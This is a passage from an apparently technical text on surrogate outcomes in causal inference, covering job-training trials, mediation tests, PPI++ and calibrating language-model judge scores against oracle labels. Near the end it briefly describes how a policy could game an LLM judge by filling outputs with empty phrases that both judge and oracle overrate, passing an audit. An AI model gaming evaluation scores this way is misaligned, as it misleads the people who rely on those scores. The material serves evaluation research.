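In a linear model, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the old records, the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

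The two main assumptions are surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to all the surrogates together, and comparability between the experiment and the old records. Athey and colleagues prove that neither assumption can be tested with this kind of data, because no dataset contains both T and Y.

Using several surrogates can also make a misleading treatment easier to spot. An advertiser who scores advertisements by clicks alone will favour clickbait, which draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest also measuring the time people spend on the website after clicking. They make the same argument for using several tests when teachers may "teach to the test". Using several measures would still not reveal a shortcut that raises all of them.

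Measurements taken after the outcome do not belong in such an index. Chetty and Imai describe an experiment that paid Indian farmers to stop burning crop residue and used satellite images to check whether they had stopped. The images record the outcome, so the payment does not affect burning through them. Chetty and Imai recommend dividing the effect on the satellite reading by the reading's sensitivity to real changes. The satellite predictions correctly identified 53 percent of the plots that farmers left unburned, so the analyst divides the measured effect by 0.53.

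### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped California welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for it. Over the next nine years, GAIN raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

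To see whether an analyst could have known this sooner, they hid Riverside's long-term outcomes and estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table gives the results for employment, in percentage points.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate | Remaining gap between treated and untreated | Gap between Riverside and other sites |
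|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so extrapolating the early average would have given nearly twice the true figure. The index using six quarters of data came within 0.3 points of the true figure. For earnings, its estimate was $239.

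Some of this success is trivial mediation, because the first six quarters make up one sixth of the nine-year average. Employment rose by 11.7 points in those quarters, which accounts for about 2 of the 6.4 points. The index only had to predict the rest.

The last two columns compare people with the same surrogates and pre-treatment characteristics. After six quarters, the treated and untreated in Riverside had almost the same long-term employment, which supports surrogacy. But employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere, a statistically significant gap that contradicts comparability. The index may still have worked because a gap that is the same at every value of S lowers treated and untreated outcomes equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

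The index also gave a more precise estimate than the nine-year data. In Chetty and Imai's figures, the standard error fell from 1.06 to 0.69 points for employment and from $56.21 to $36.34 for earnings, both reductions of 35 percent. (The detailed tables in the paper show a larger fall for employment, from 1.2 to 0.6 points.) Under surrogacy, any variation in Y that S does not predict is noise unrelated to the treatment, and the index leaves it out. If surrogacy is false, the index estimates a different quantity from the treatment effect on Y, and the smaller standard error does not account for that possibility.

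The estimate depends mostly on the assumptions. With six quarters of data and no surrogacy assumption, Athey and colleagues can only place the effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If they keep surrogacy but drop comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

### What each added surrogate costs

If every path from T to Y already passes through the chosen surrogates, adding another variable cannot open a path around them. Adding surrogates therefore makes it more plausible that T has no direct arrow to Y, but it can still make the index worse.

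Suppose later earnings are Y = S + U, where S is 1 for people who have a job after one year, U is 1 for people with family connections, and each is 0 otherwise. Half the population has connections, and early jobs are equally common with and without them. A course raises the share of people with early jobs from one quarter to three quarters, so it raises average earnings by half a unit. An index based on S alone predicts exactly this increase.

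The index could also include ownership of a business suit. In the old records, the people with suits are exactly the people with connections, so jobs and suits together predict everyone's earnings perfectly. But the course also gives every participant a suit, which raises suit ownership from half of them to all of them. The index then predicts a gain of one unit, twice the true figure, even though adding suits improved its fit to the old records. Owning a suit only indicates connections, so the free suits are a metric side channel.

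Anderer, Kaynar and Mitrofanov, in *Redesigning Policies for Lasting Impact with Causal Graphs*, found similar false positives in data from Uganda, where a programme gave young adults cash grants of about $400 to train and start a trade. After four years, recipients earned 38 percent more than the control group. After nine years, most of the difference had disappeared, although recipients still owned more durable assets and were more likely to practise a skilled trade.

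Anderer and colleagues split the districts into an experimental and an observational sample. When they used every short-term variable as a surrogate, they found significant effects on outcomes that had shown none in the nine-year trial. They then used an algorithm to learn a causal graph from the data and kept only the variables on a path from the grant to the outcome. With these surrogates, they reproduced the nine-year pattern, even with only two years of experimental data. The comparison shows that using every available variable is not a safe default. However, it covers only one programme with a known answer, and inferring causal arrows from patterns of independence also relies on assumptions.

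Richer surrogates also make the estimate depend more on the old records. Suppose half the people in an experiment receive the treatment, and let ρ(s) be the treated share among people with surrogate value s. From a result that Athey and colleagues prove, the index's error is the average over people of two terms:

4ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s)) × (the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated people at s)

+ (4ρ(s) − 2) × (the gap in outcomes between the experiment and the old records at s).

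| Treated share at s | Weight on the gap between treated and untreated | Weight on the gap between experiment and records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

As an evaluator adds surrogates that respond to the treatment, S predicts more accurately who was treated, and the weights approach those in the last row of the table. In that row, S identifies the treated perfectly, as it did when it included a note of who took the course. Failures of surrogacy then cause no error in the estimate, but the estimate relies entirely on old records, which may contain nobody like the people who took the new treatment.

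Adding variables to S also leaves fewer people in the records at each value of S. Six quarters of employment, each recorded as yes or no, allow 64 histories, so the 13,725 people in the California records would average 214 per history. Twelve quarters allow 4,096 histories, with an average of just over 3 people each, and 36 quarters allow almost 69 billion. A linear regression avoids the need for many people with each history by assuming that each quarter of employment adds a fixed amount to the prediction, but Athey and colleagues warn that a linear form may be inadequate when surrogates interact with people's characteristics. A new treatment may also produce combinations that no one in the records had, and predictions for those combinations depend entirely on the regression's assumed form.

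When S is a language model's reply, almost every reply is new. Jin and Syrgkanis's formula requires only that a reply could have occurred in the experiment, but an evaluator has to estimate the value of a new reply from features it shares with other replies. The chosen features may again leave something out.

Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a shared library of indices that lists, for each long-term outcome, the smallest set of surrogates that has matched it across several studies. They report that a single six-quarter index also predicted how GAIN's effects differed between sites, some of which emphasised training over taking any available job. This is a reason to try six quarters of data on the next job-training programme, but a much weaker reason to trust them for a programme that works differently, such as by moving people to another city.

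## How to test for side channels and audit a metric

An evaluator who wants to reuse an index on a new programme can check it once some people in that programme have both a surrogate score and an outcome. Data on these people can sometimes refute full mediation but can never prove it. Athey and colleagues proved that, without such people, the data cannot contradict the assumptions behind the index.

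### What data can show about a missing arrow

The coin example, in which early jobs and family connections both raised later earnings, shows why proof is impossible. Among people who skipped the job-training course, half had no early job and earned 0, and half had one and earned 2. Everyone who took the course had an early job, and half earned 1 and half earned 2.

Imagine a second town where connections don't matter. Among people who skip the course, luck alone decides who finds an early job, and those who find one earn 2. Everyone who takes the course gets an early job, but the course teaches half of them bad habits, and that half earns 1 instead of 2. Nothing confounds S and Y, and the course has an average direct effect of −0.5 on Y.

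A trial would produce identical records in either town, so a larger trial would not help tell the towns apart. Randomly giving early jobs to people who skipped the course would, because those given jobs would earn an average of 1.5 in the first town and 2 in the second. Measuring connections would also work.

Some data can rule out full mediation, however strong the confounding. Suppose the course never prevents anyone from getting an early job, and let Y be home ownership after ten years. Participants without an early job would then have lacked one without the course too, so under full mediation the course does not affect whether they own a home. The untreated group without early jobs includes the same kind of people, plus some who would have found work if they had taken the course. Under full mediation, the share of the whole treated group who have no early job and later own a home therefore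 cannot be larger than the same share of the untreated group. If the share is 8 percent in the treated group and 5 percent in the untreated group of a large trial, the course has a side channel. The reverse result would be consistent with either full mediation or a side channel.

Kwon and Roth (2024) developed a test of full mediation based on inequalities of this kind. The test requires no assumption about confounders, but the data can satisfy the inequalities even when a side channel is large.

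### A joint test of mediation and confounding

Economists often test for a direct effect by regressing the outcome on the treatment and the surrogate. If the coefficient on the treatment is close to zero, they conclude that the surrogate explains the whole effect. In the first town, confounding produces a coefficient of −0.5 even though the direct effect is zero.

*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) uses the same comparison to test a different hypothesis. The hypothesis is that full mediation holds and that no confounder remains, so that Y(s) is independent of S among people with the same pre-treatment characteristics X.

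Together these imply that, among people with the same S and X, the outcome is independent of the treatment. This is Prentice's criterion with the characteristics X added. Huber and colleagues prove that this independence in turn implies those conditions, under some assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same X, and at every value of X it must affect S for some people. Neither the outcome nor the surrogate may influence anything that comes before it. The last assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables joined by an open path in the graph are statistically dependent.

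The proof examines the paths from T to Y that are open when S and X are held fixed. One is a direct arrow, and the other runs through a confounder of S and Y. The treatment and the confounder both affect S, which makes S a collider, so holding S fixed makes the two statistically dependent. The treatment has to affect S because otherwise S would not be a collider, and the test could not detect the confounder.

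Faithfulness excludes exact cancellation, such as the earlier case in which the value of a certificate offset the missing connections.

### How the test works

Let μ(s, x, t) be the average outcome among people with surrogate s, characteristics x and treatment t, and let

Δ(s, x) = μ(s, x, 1) − μ(s, x, 0).

Under the joint hypothesis, Δ is zero everywhere. The test estimates a single number,

θ = average of Δ² + average of Δ,

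and checks whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The procedure, called double machine learning, has four steps:

1. Split the sample into five parts.
2. For each part, use the other four to learn μ and the probability p(s, x) that a person with those values received the treatment. Huber and colleagues use the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero and can therefore handle hundreds of characteristics.
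3. Correct the estimated Δ with the prediction errors of the people left out, giving more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for their S and X.
4. Average over everyone and divide by the standard error.

The correction in step 3 makes the result insensitive to small errors in μ and p. Only the product of the two errors has to shrink to zero quickly, so each model can be fairly imprecise. Predicting each person's outcome with a model fitted without their data keeps overfitting from distorting the test.

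θ can be zero even when there is a violation. In the first town, Δ is −0.5 among people with early jobs, so θ is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. If the course also did half a unit of direct harm, Δ would be −1 and θ would be 1 − 1 = 0, even though the violation would be worse. This result depends on the units, and θ would be very large if earnings were measured in dollars instead of units of $10,000. An analyst should therefore look at the estimates of Δ as well as at θ.

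Huber and colleagues simulated trials with 200 background characteristics. The table gives the share of trials in which the test rejected the joint hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

| Violation | 1,000 people | 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Confounder explaining 20% of the remaining variation | 28.2% | 73.6% |
| Direct effect equal to 20% of the total effect | 20.8% | 83.5% |

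The false alarm rate is right, but a trial of 1,000 people misses a direct effect of this size about four times in five.

### What a rejection and a pass mean

If the background assumptions hold, a rejection means that there is a direct effect, a confounder or both, but it does not show which. Either fault is serious for an evaluator who wants to know how much of an effect runs through the surrogate, because it prevents the evaluator from determining that amount from the data.

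A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the sample may be too small or two faults may offset each other. The implemented test also compares only averages, so it can miss a treatment that changes the spread of outcomes at a given surrogate value. The test uses only outcomes that occurred, so it cannot directly check what someone with an early job would have earned without it. Huber and colleagues consider violations confined to such unobserved outcomes unlikely, because only a very particular mechanism could produce them without also affecting the observed ones.

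If the treatment was not randomised, passing the test does not rule out a hidden trait that influences both the treatment and the surrogate, because the independence can hold anyway. When the simulations included such a confounder, the test rejected in only 5.6 percent of the smaller trials and 4.9 percent of the larger ones. The effect of S on Y may then be sound, but the effect of T on S is still unknown.

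Huber and colleagues show that comparing two estimates of the treatment's effect, one from the front-door formula and one from adjusting for X, is a weaker check. Both estimates average over surrogate values, so direct effects of opposite sign at different values can cancel.

### Two field experiments

The Thinking Healthy Programme gave cognitive behavioural therapy to depressed mothers in rural Pakistan. Seven years later, treated women had more control over household finances and were more likely to work outside the home. The original researchers suggested that therapy had strengthened the women's support at home, since more of them had a grandmother living with them and they reported better relationships with their husbands. Therapy might also have worked directly, for instance by raising women's confidence in their abilities.

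The second experiment took place in Saudi Arabia, where married men tended to underestimate how many other men supported women working outside the home. Researchers told a random group of these men the true share. The candidate surrogate is whether a man signed his wife up for a job-matching service. The men who were told the true share did so more often, and their wives were later more likely to apply for jobs outside the home.

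The table gives p-values from the joint test and from Kwon and Roth's test of full mediation alone. Small values count against the hypothesis.

| Surrogate | Joint test | Full mediation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: grandmother at home | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Pakistan: relationship with husband | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Pakistan: both together | 0.013 | 0.654 |
| Saudi Arabia: signing up | 0.004 | 0.020 |

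In Saudi Arabia, both tests reject the hypothesis that the information worked only through the service. Kwon and Roth estimate that the information directly affected at least 11 percent of the men who would not have signed up whether or not they received it.

The row for both Pakistani surrogates is harder to interpret. Support at home may carry the whole effect, and the joint test may reject because an unmeasured trait such as resilience improves both a woman's relationships and her finances. Or there may be a side channel too small for the inequalities to detect. The tests also differ in that only the joint test adjusts for background characteristics, and it uses fewer women (503, against 568 to 585 in Kwon and Roth's tests of the single surrogates). The evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations, so an evaluator could not safely credit the whole gain to support at home.

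### How intervals fail as the direct effect grows

A hypothesis test gives a yes-or-no result, but an evaluator also needs to know how much a side channel distorts the estimate. Chen compares seven estimation methods for product experiments across eleven simulated settings. For example, a retailer enrols customers in an email experiment over four weeks and counts purchases within two weeks of the email. After two and a half weeks, every enrolled customer has a record of website visits, but only a fifth have a complete purchase outcome, called a label.

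In the setting that bears most on side channels, there are 10,000 people, a random 20 percent of them labelled, and

S = 5 + X + 0.3T + noise

Y = 0.5S + 0.2X + δT + noise.

The treatment raises Y by 0.15 through the surrogate and by δ directly. Chen increases δ and records how often each method's 95 percent interval contains the true total effect, over 2,000 simulated experiments at each step. Four of the methods show the pattern:

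- The naive surrogate multiplies the treatment's effect on S by the slope of Y on S among labelled people.
- The surrogate index works as before, but learns its predictions from the labelled people instead of old records.
- The labels-only method compares the outcomes of treated and untreated labelled people and ignores S.
- PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, makes the same comparison and uses the predictions to reduce its noise.

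| Direct share of total effect | Naive surrogate | Surrogate index | Labels only | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 68.2% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 2.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The naive surrogate's coverage starts below 95 percent because X raises both S and Y, which makes the slope too steep. Coverage later collapses because of the direct effect. At a direct-effect share of 0.4, the true effect is 0.25, but the index estimates about 0.15. Its typical error without a direct effect is 0.025, so its interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.20, well below the true effect. A larger sample would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

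### Why labels protect an estimate

All four methods use labels, so having labels is not enough. The naive surrogate and the index use them only to learn how Y varies with S. The two methods that remain reliable compare labelled outcomes between the treated and the untreated, which captures effects through every path from T to Y, including paths missing from the causal diagram.

PPI++ computes

labelled outcome difference + λ × (predicted difference among everyone − predicted difference among the labelled).

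All the differences are between treated and untreated people, and λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the true effect is 0.25, but the predicted difference among everyone is 0.15 because the predictions miss the direct effect. By chance, the treated people in the labelled group have unusually high surrogate values, which raises that group's predicted difference to 0.18 and its outcome difference to 0.28. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.28 + (0.15 − 0.18) = 0.25, so the predictions correct the chance error without adding their own.

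This works because random labelling makes the bracketed term average zero, however bad the predictions are. Chen proves this exactly for a fixed prediction rule, and approximately for one learned from the same experiment. When there is no direct effect, PPI++ is less precise than the surrogate index. Its typical error is 0.051, compared with 0.025 for the surrogate index and 0.071 for labels only.

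The protection fails if the labelled people are unrepresentative. In a real experiment, the people with complete outcomes are those who enrolled first. Chen simulated a direct effect that grew during enrolment. When only the earliest fifth of people were labelled, labels-only and PPI++ both underestimated the effect by about a third. The labels-only intervals covered the true effect 67.5 percent of the time, and the PPI++ intervals covered it 56.8 percent of the time. When the labelled people were chosen at random instead, both methods' intervals covered it 95.2 percent of the time.

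Rare outcomes are also a problem. In samples of 30,000 users from an advertising experiment by Criteo, PPI++ intervals covered their target only 85 percent of the time. Each sample had about 900 labelled users in the control group. With fewer than two purchases per thousand users, those 900 made only one or two purchases between them on average, which is too few for the usual confidence interval formula to work.

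### Side channels too small to detect

An evaluator with labels might compute both the PPI++ and surrogate index estimates, then use the surrogate index, which is more precise, if the two agree. Chen's test checks for agreement by dividing the gap between the estimates by its standard error. In the simulated setting above, with a direct share of 0.2, the surrogate index's interval contains the true value only 68 percent of the time, but the test finds a significant gap in only 13.6 percent of experiments.

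Chen calls this the detection-damage gap. With 10,000 people, direct shares between about 0.09 and 0.37 push the index's coverage below 90 percent, but the test misses them more than half the time. With 100,000 people, the range moves down to between 0.03 and 0.16. It doesn't disappear because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive but also narrows the index's interval, so a smaller bias is enough to reduce coverage.

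Passing the test is weak evidence that there is no direct effect. With 10,000 people, the test has an even chance of detecting a direct effect of 0.089, which implies a standard error of about 0.045 for the gap between the two estimates. Even if the estimates agreed perfectly, the data would be compatible with direct effects of up to 0.09 in either direction, which is 60 percent of the effect that runs through the surrogate. When the direct share is 0.2 or 0.4, teams that report the index whenever the test passes get intervals that cover the true value about 70 percent of the time.

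Chen found the same pattern in real records from an experiment in which a retailer emailed two thirds of 64,000 customers. S was a website visit and Y a purchase. The emails increased visits, and 6.4 percent of emailed visitors bought something, against 5.4 percent of other visitors. That one-point difference gave the surrogate index an error of 25 percent. Chen repeatedly hid a random 80 percent of the outcomes and checked how often each interval contained the full-sample result. The index's interval contained it in 7.2 percent of the splits, and the test flagged a problem in 11.4 percent.

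The Criteo experiment, with almost 14 million users, had a similar difference among visitors, and the test caught the problem in every split. In subsamples, the test needed about a million users to catch it half the time, although the index's interval already failed badly with 30,000.

### Auditing a judge's score with trusted labels

Landesberg and Narayan require less of a surrogate. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, compares policies, which are language model configurations that may differ in model, prompt or settings. S is a cheap score from a language model judge, and Y is a label from an oracle, a trusted but expensive source. Both are measurements of the same answer, so full mediation is not the relevant condition.

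The evaluator first obtains oracle labels for a small random share of a base policy's answers and learns a function f(S, X) that converts the judge's score S, together with covariates X, into an expected label. The function must not decrease as the score rises, and its average must match the average label. X can include the length of an answer, which helps if the judge overrates long answers. The evaluator then generates new answers with every other policy, has the judge score them, and averages f(S, X) for each policy.

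For a single answer, the residual is ε = Y − f(S, X). For any policy t,

E[Y | do(t)] − E[f(S, X) | do(t)] = E[ε | do(t)].

The error in a policy's average equals its mean residual by the definition of ε, whatever the causal graph looks like. A small random sample of labels from that policy is enough to estimate it. The audit tests separately for each policy whether the mean residual is zero. If a policy passes, the evaluator keeps the calibration. If it fails, the evaluator must recalibrate with labels from that policy or make no claim about its absolute quality.

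Outcome and metric side channels both affect this number if they shift the average. The joint test of Huber and colleagues is stricter in one respect, because it checks for differences at every value of S and X, while the audit checks only for an error in the average. That error is what matters for choosing the policy with the best average outcome.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Five policies answered the prompts: the base policy, a clone of it, a premium model, a version with an engineered prompt, and an adversarial policy designed to be unhelpful. An oracle label cost sixteen times as much as a judge's score. With labels for 5 percent of the prompts, the method ordered 99 percent of policy pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost. Its average accuracy across all the sample sizes and label shares they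 tried was 94 percent. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy, so some of these comparisons were probably easy.

Confidence intervals on the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals that allowed for calibration uncertainty contained it about 95 percent of the time. When only 5 percent of prompts had labels, calibration uncertainty made up about 90 percent of the total variance, so scoring more answers with the judge would have done little to narrow the intervals.

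They also tried reusing the base policy's old answers, giving more weight to those another policy would have been likely to give. Even after they stabilised the weights, this ordered only 47 percent of pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. The old answers included too few that were typical of the other policies.

The clone, the premium model and the engineered prompt all passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overestimated that policy's average label by 0.31. The calibration was learned from answers that sincerely tried to help, and it did not hold for deliberately useless ones.

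### What a zero mean residual can hide

The oracle in this benchmark was a language model, GPT-5. The −0.31 therefore measures disagreement between two models, and the benchmark does not show how well either matches what people want. If both models gave high scores to the same empty phrases, a policy that filled its outputs with them could pass with a residual of zero. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, two judges both gave undeserved credit to invented platform policies.

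Errors can also cancel within a policy. Suppose the calibrated score is 0.2 too high on medical questions and 0.2 too low on programming questions. If the prompts are half of each, the mean residual is zero. If medical questions later make up 80 percent of the traffic, the mean score will be too high by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, although the policy has not changed. Even before the traffic changes, these errors will mislead an evaluator who uses the scores to choose a different policy for each kind of question. Testing the residual separately for each kind of question would reveal the problem, but it takes more labels.

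Small audits, like the tests above, can miss small shifts. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.025. An audit of that size would detect a shift of 0.31 almost every time but usually miss a shift of 0.03, which might be larger than the difference between two good models.

### Detecting gaming without a trusted label

Sometimes nobody can supply a trusted label, but many organisations report the same kind of score. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for patients whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. An insurer can therefore earn more by recording diagnoses aggressively, which is a metric side channel from the insurer to the recorded illness.

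One way to look for a side channel is to use the choice of insurer as the treatment and the recorded diagnoses as the outcome. Suppose patients with the same age, history and earlier diagnoses would have three recorded conditions with insurer A and four with insurer B. If the insurers don't affect how ill people are, and their patients don't differ in unmeasured ways, B records one more condition than A for the same state of health.

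The comparison ranks insurers but doesn't measure how much any of them exaggerates. If A adds one false diagnosis per patient and B adds two, the difference is the same as if A were honest and B added one. B might also rank higher because it finds real illness that A overlooks. A high rank is a reason to examine a sample of medical files, so the audit still needs trusted labels.

### What to do after a failed test

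If the test exposes a side channel, the evaluator can try to measure it and add it to the metric. Chen used the Criteo records to build a simulation in which the advertisement affected purchases through user engagement as well as website visits. With visits alone, the index underestimated the effect by about 65 percent. The table shows the results when the index also included engagement.

| Part of the direct effect that engagement carries | Error of the index | Coverage | Test raises an alarm |
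|---|---|---|---|
| None | −63.5% | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Half | −31.5% | 80.0% | 5.6% |
| All | −0.4% | 95.4% | 5.0% |

Adding a signal helps roughly in proportion to the share of the direct effect it carries. The middle row is the dangerous case because the index still misses almost a third of the effect, but the alarm rate is close to what chance alone would produce. If the joint test failed because of a confounder, the evaluator needs to measure the confounder rather than add paths.

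When the missing path cannot be measured, a bound on the direct effect may be enough. In Chen's linear model, an index that uses the true m misses exactly δ. An index learned from labels misses 99.4 percent of δ in the simulated setting, because the regression wrongly attributes a little of the direct effect to the surrogate. So if the index predicts a gain of 0.15 and the evaluator has reason to believe δ lies between −0.05 and 0.10, the total gain lies between about 0.10 and 0.25, before allowing for sampling error. Only a direct harm larger than 0.15 would reverse the conclusion. For a choice among several treatments, the earlier loss bound applies.

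Labels can supply the range for δ, because the gap between PPI++ and the index is an estimate of the direct effect. A gap of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.045 gives a range from about 0.01 to 0.19. This assumes that nothing else, such as a badly specified prediction rule, contributes to the gap.

A third response is to keep the metric but restrict the actions it is used to evaluate. Under Landesberg and Narayan's rule, evaluators withhold claims about the unhelpful policy but keep using the calibration for the policies that passed. The job-training centre could likewise keep its employment score and forbid staff to phone friendly employers. A restriction works only if someone can enforce it, and an optimiser may find an action that the rule should have forbidden but didn't.

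Otherwise the evaluator has to measure the outcome, though not necessarily wait for everyone's result. In Chen's email example, PPI++ at week 2.5 is as precise as labels alone would be about half a week later. A valid surrogate index at week 2.5 would be slightly more precise than the complete outcomes at week six, so not relying on the surrogate can delay an equally precise estimate by more than three weeks.

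Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often the surrogate points the wrong way. Chen simulated a company that runs 200 small experiments and launches every change with a statistically significant gain. Half the changes had no effect, and launching those did no harm. When the surrogate was valid, the company lost about 40 percent of the attainable benefit with the index and 74 percent with PPI++, mostly because PPI++ is less precise and missed many good changes. Chen then made the surrogate point the wrong way in a tenth of the experiments. The index still lost less overall, 55 percent against 72, but its average number of harmful launches per 200 experiments rose from 0.23 to more than 3, while the average for PPI++ stayed below one.
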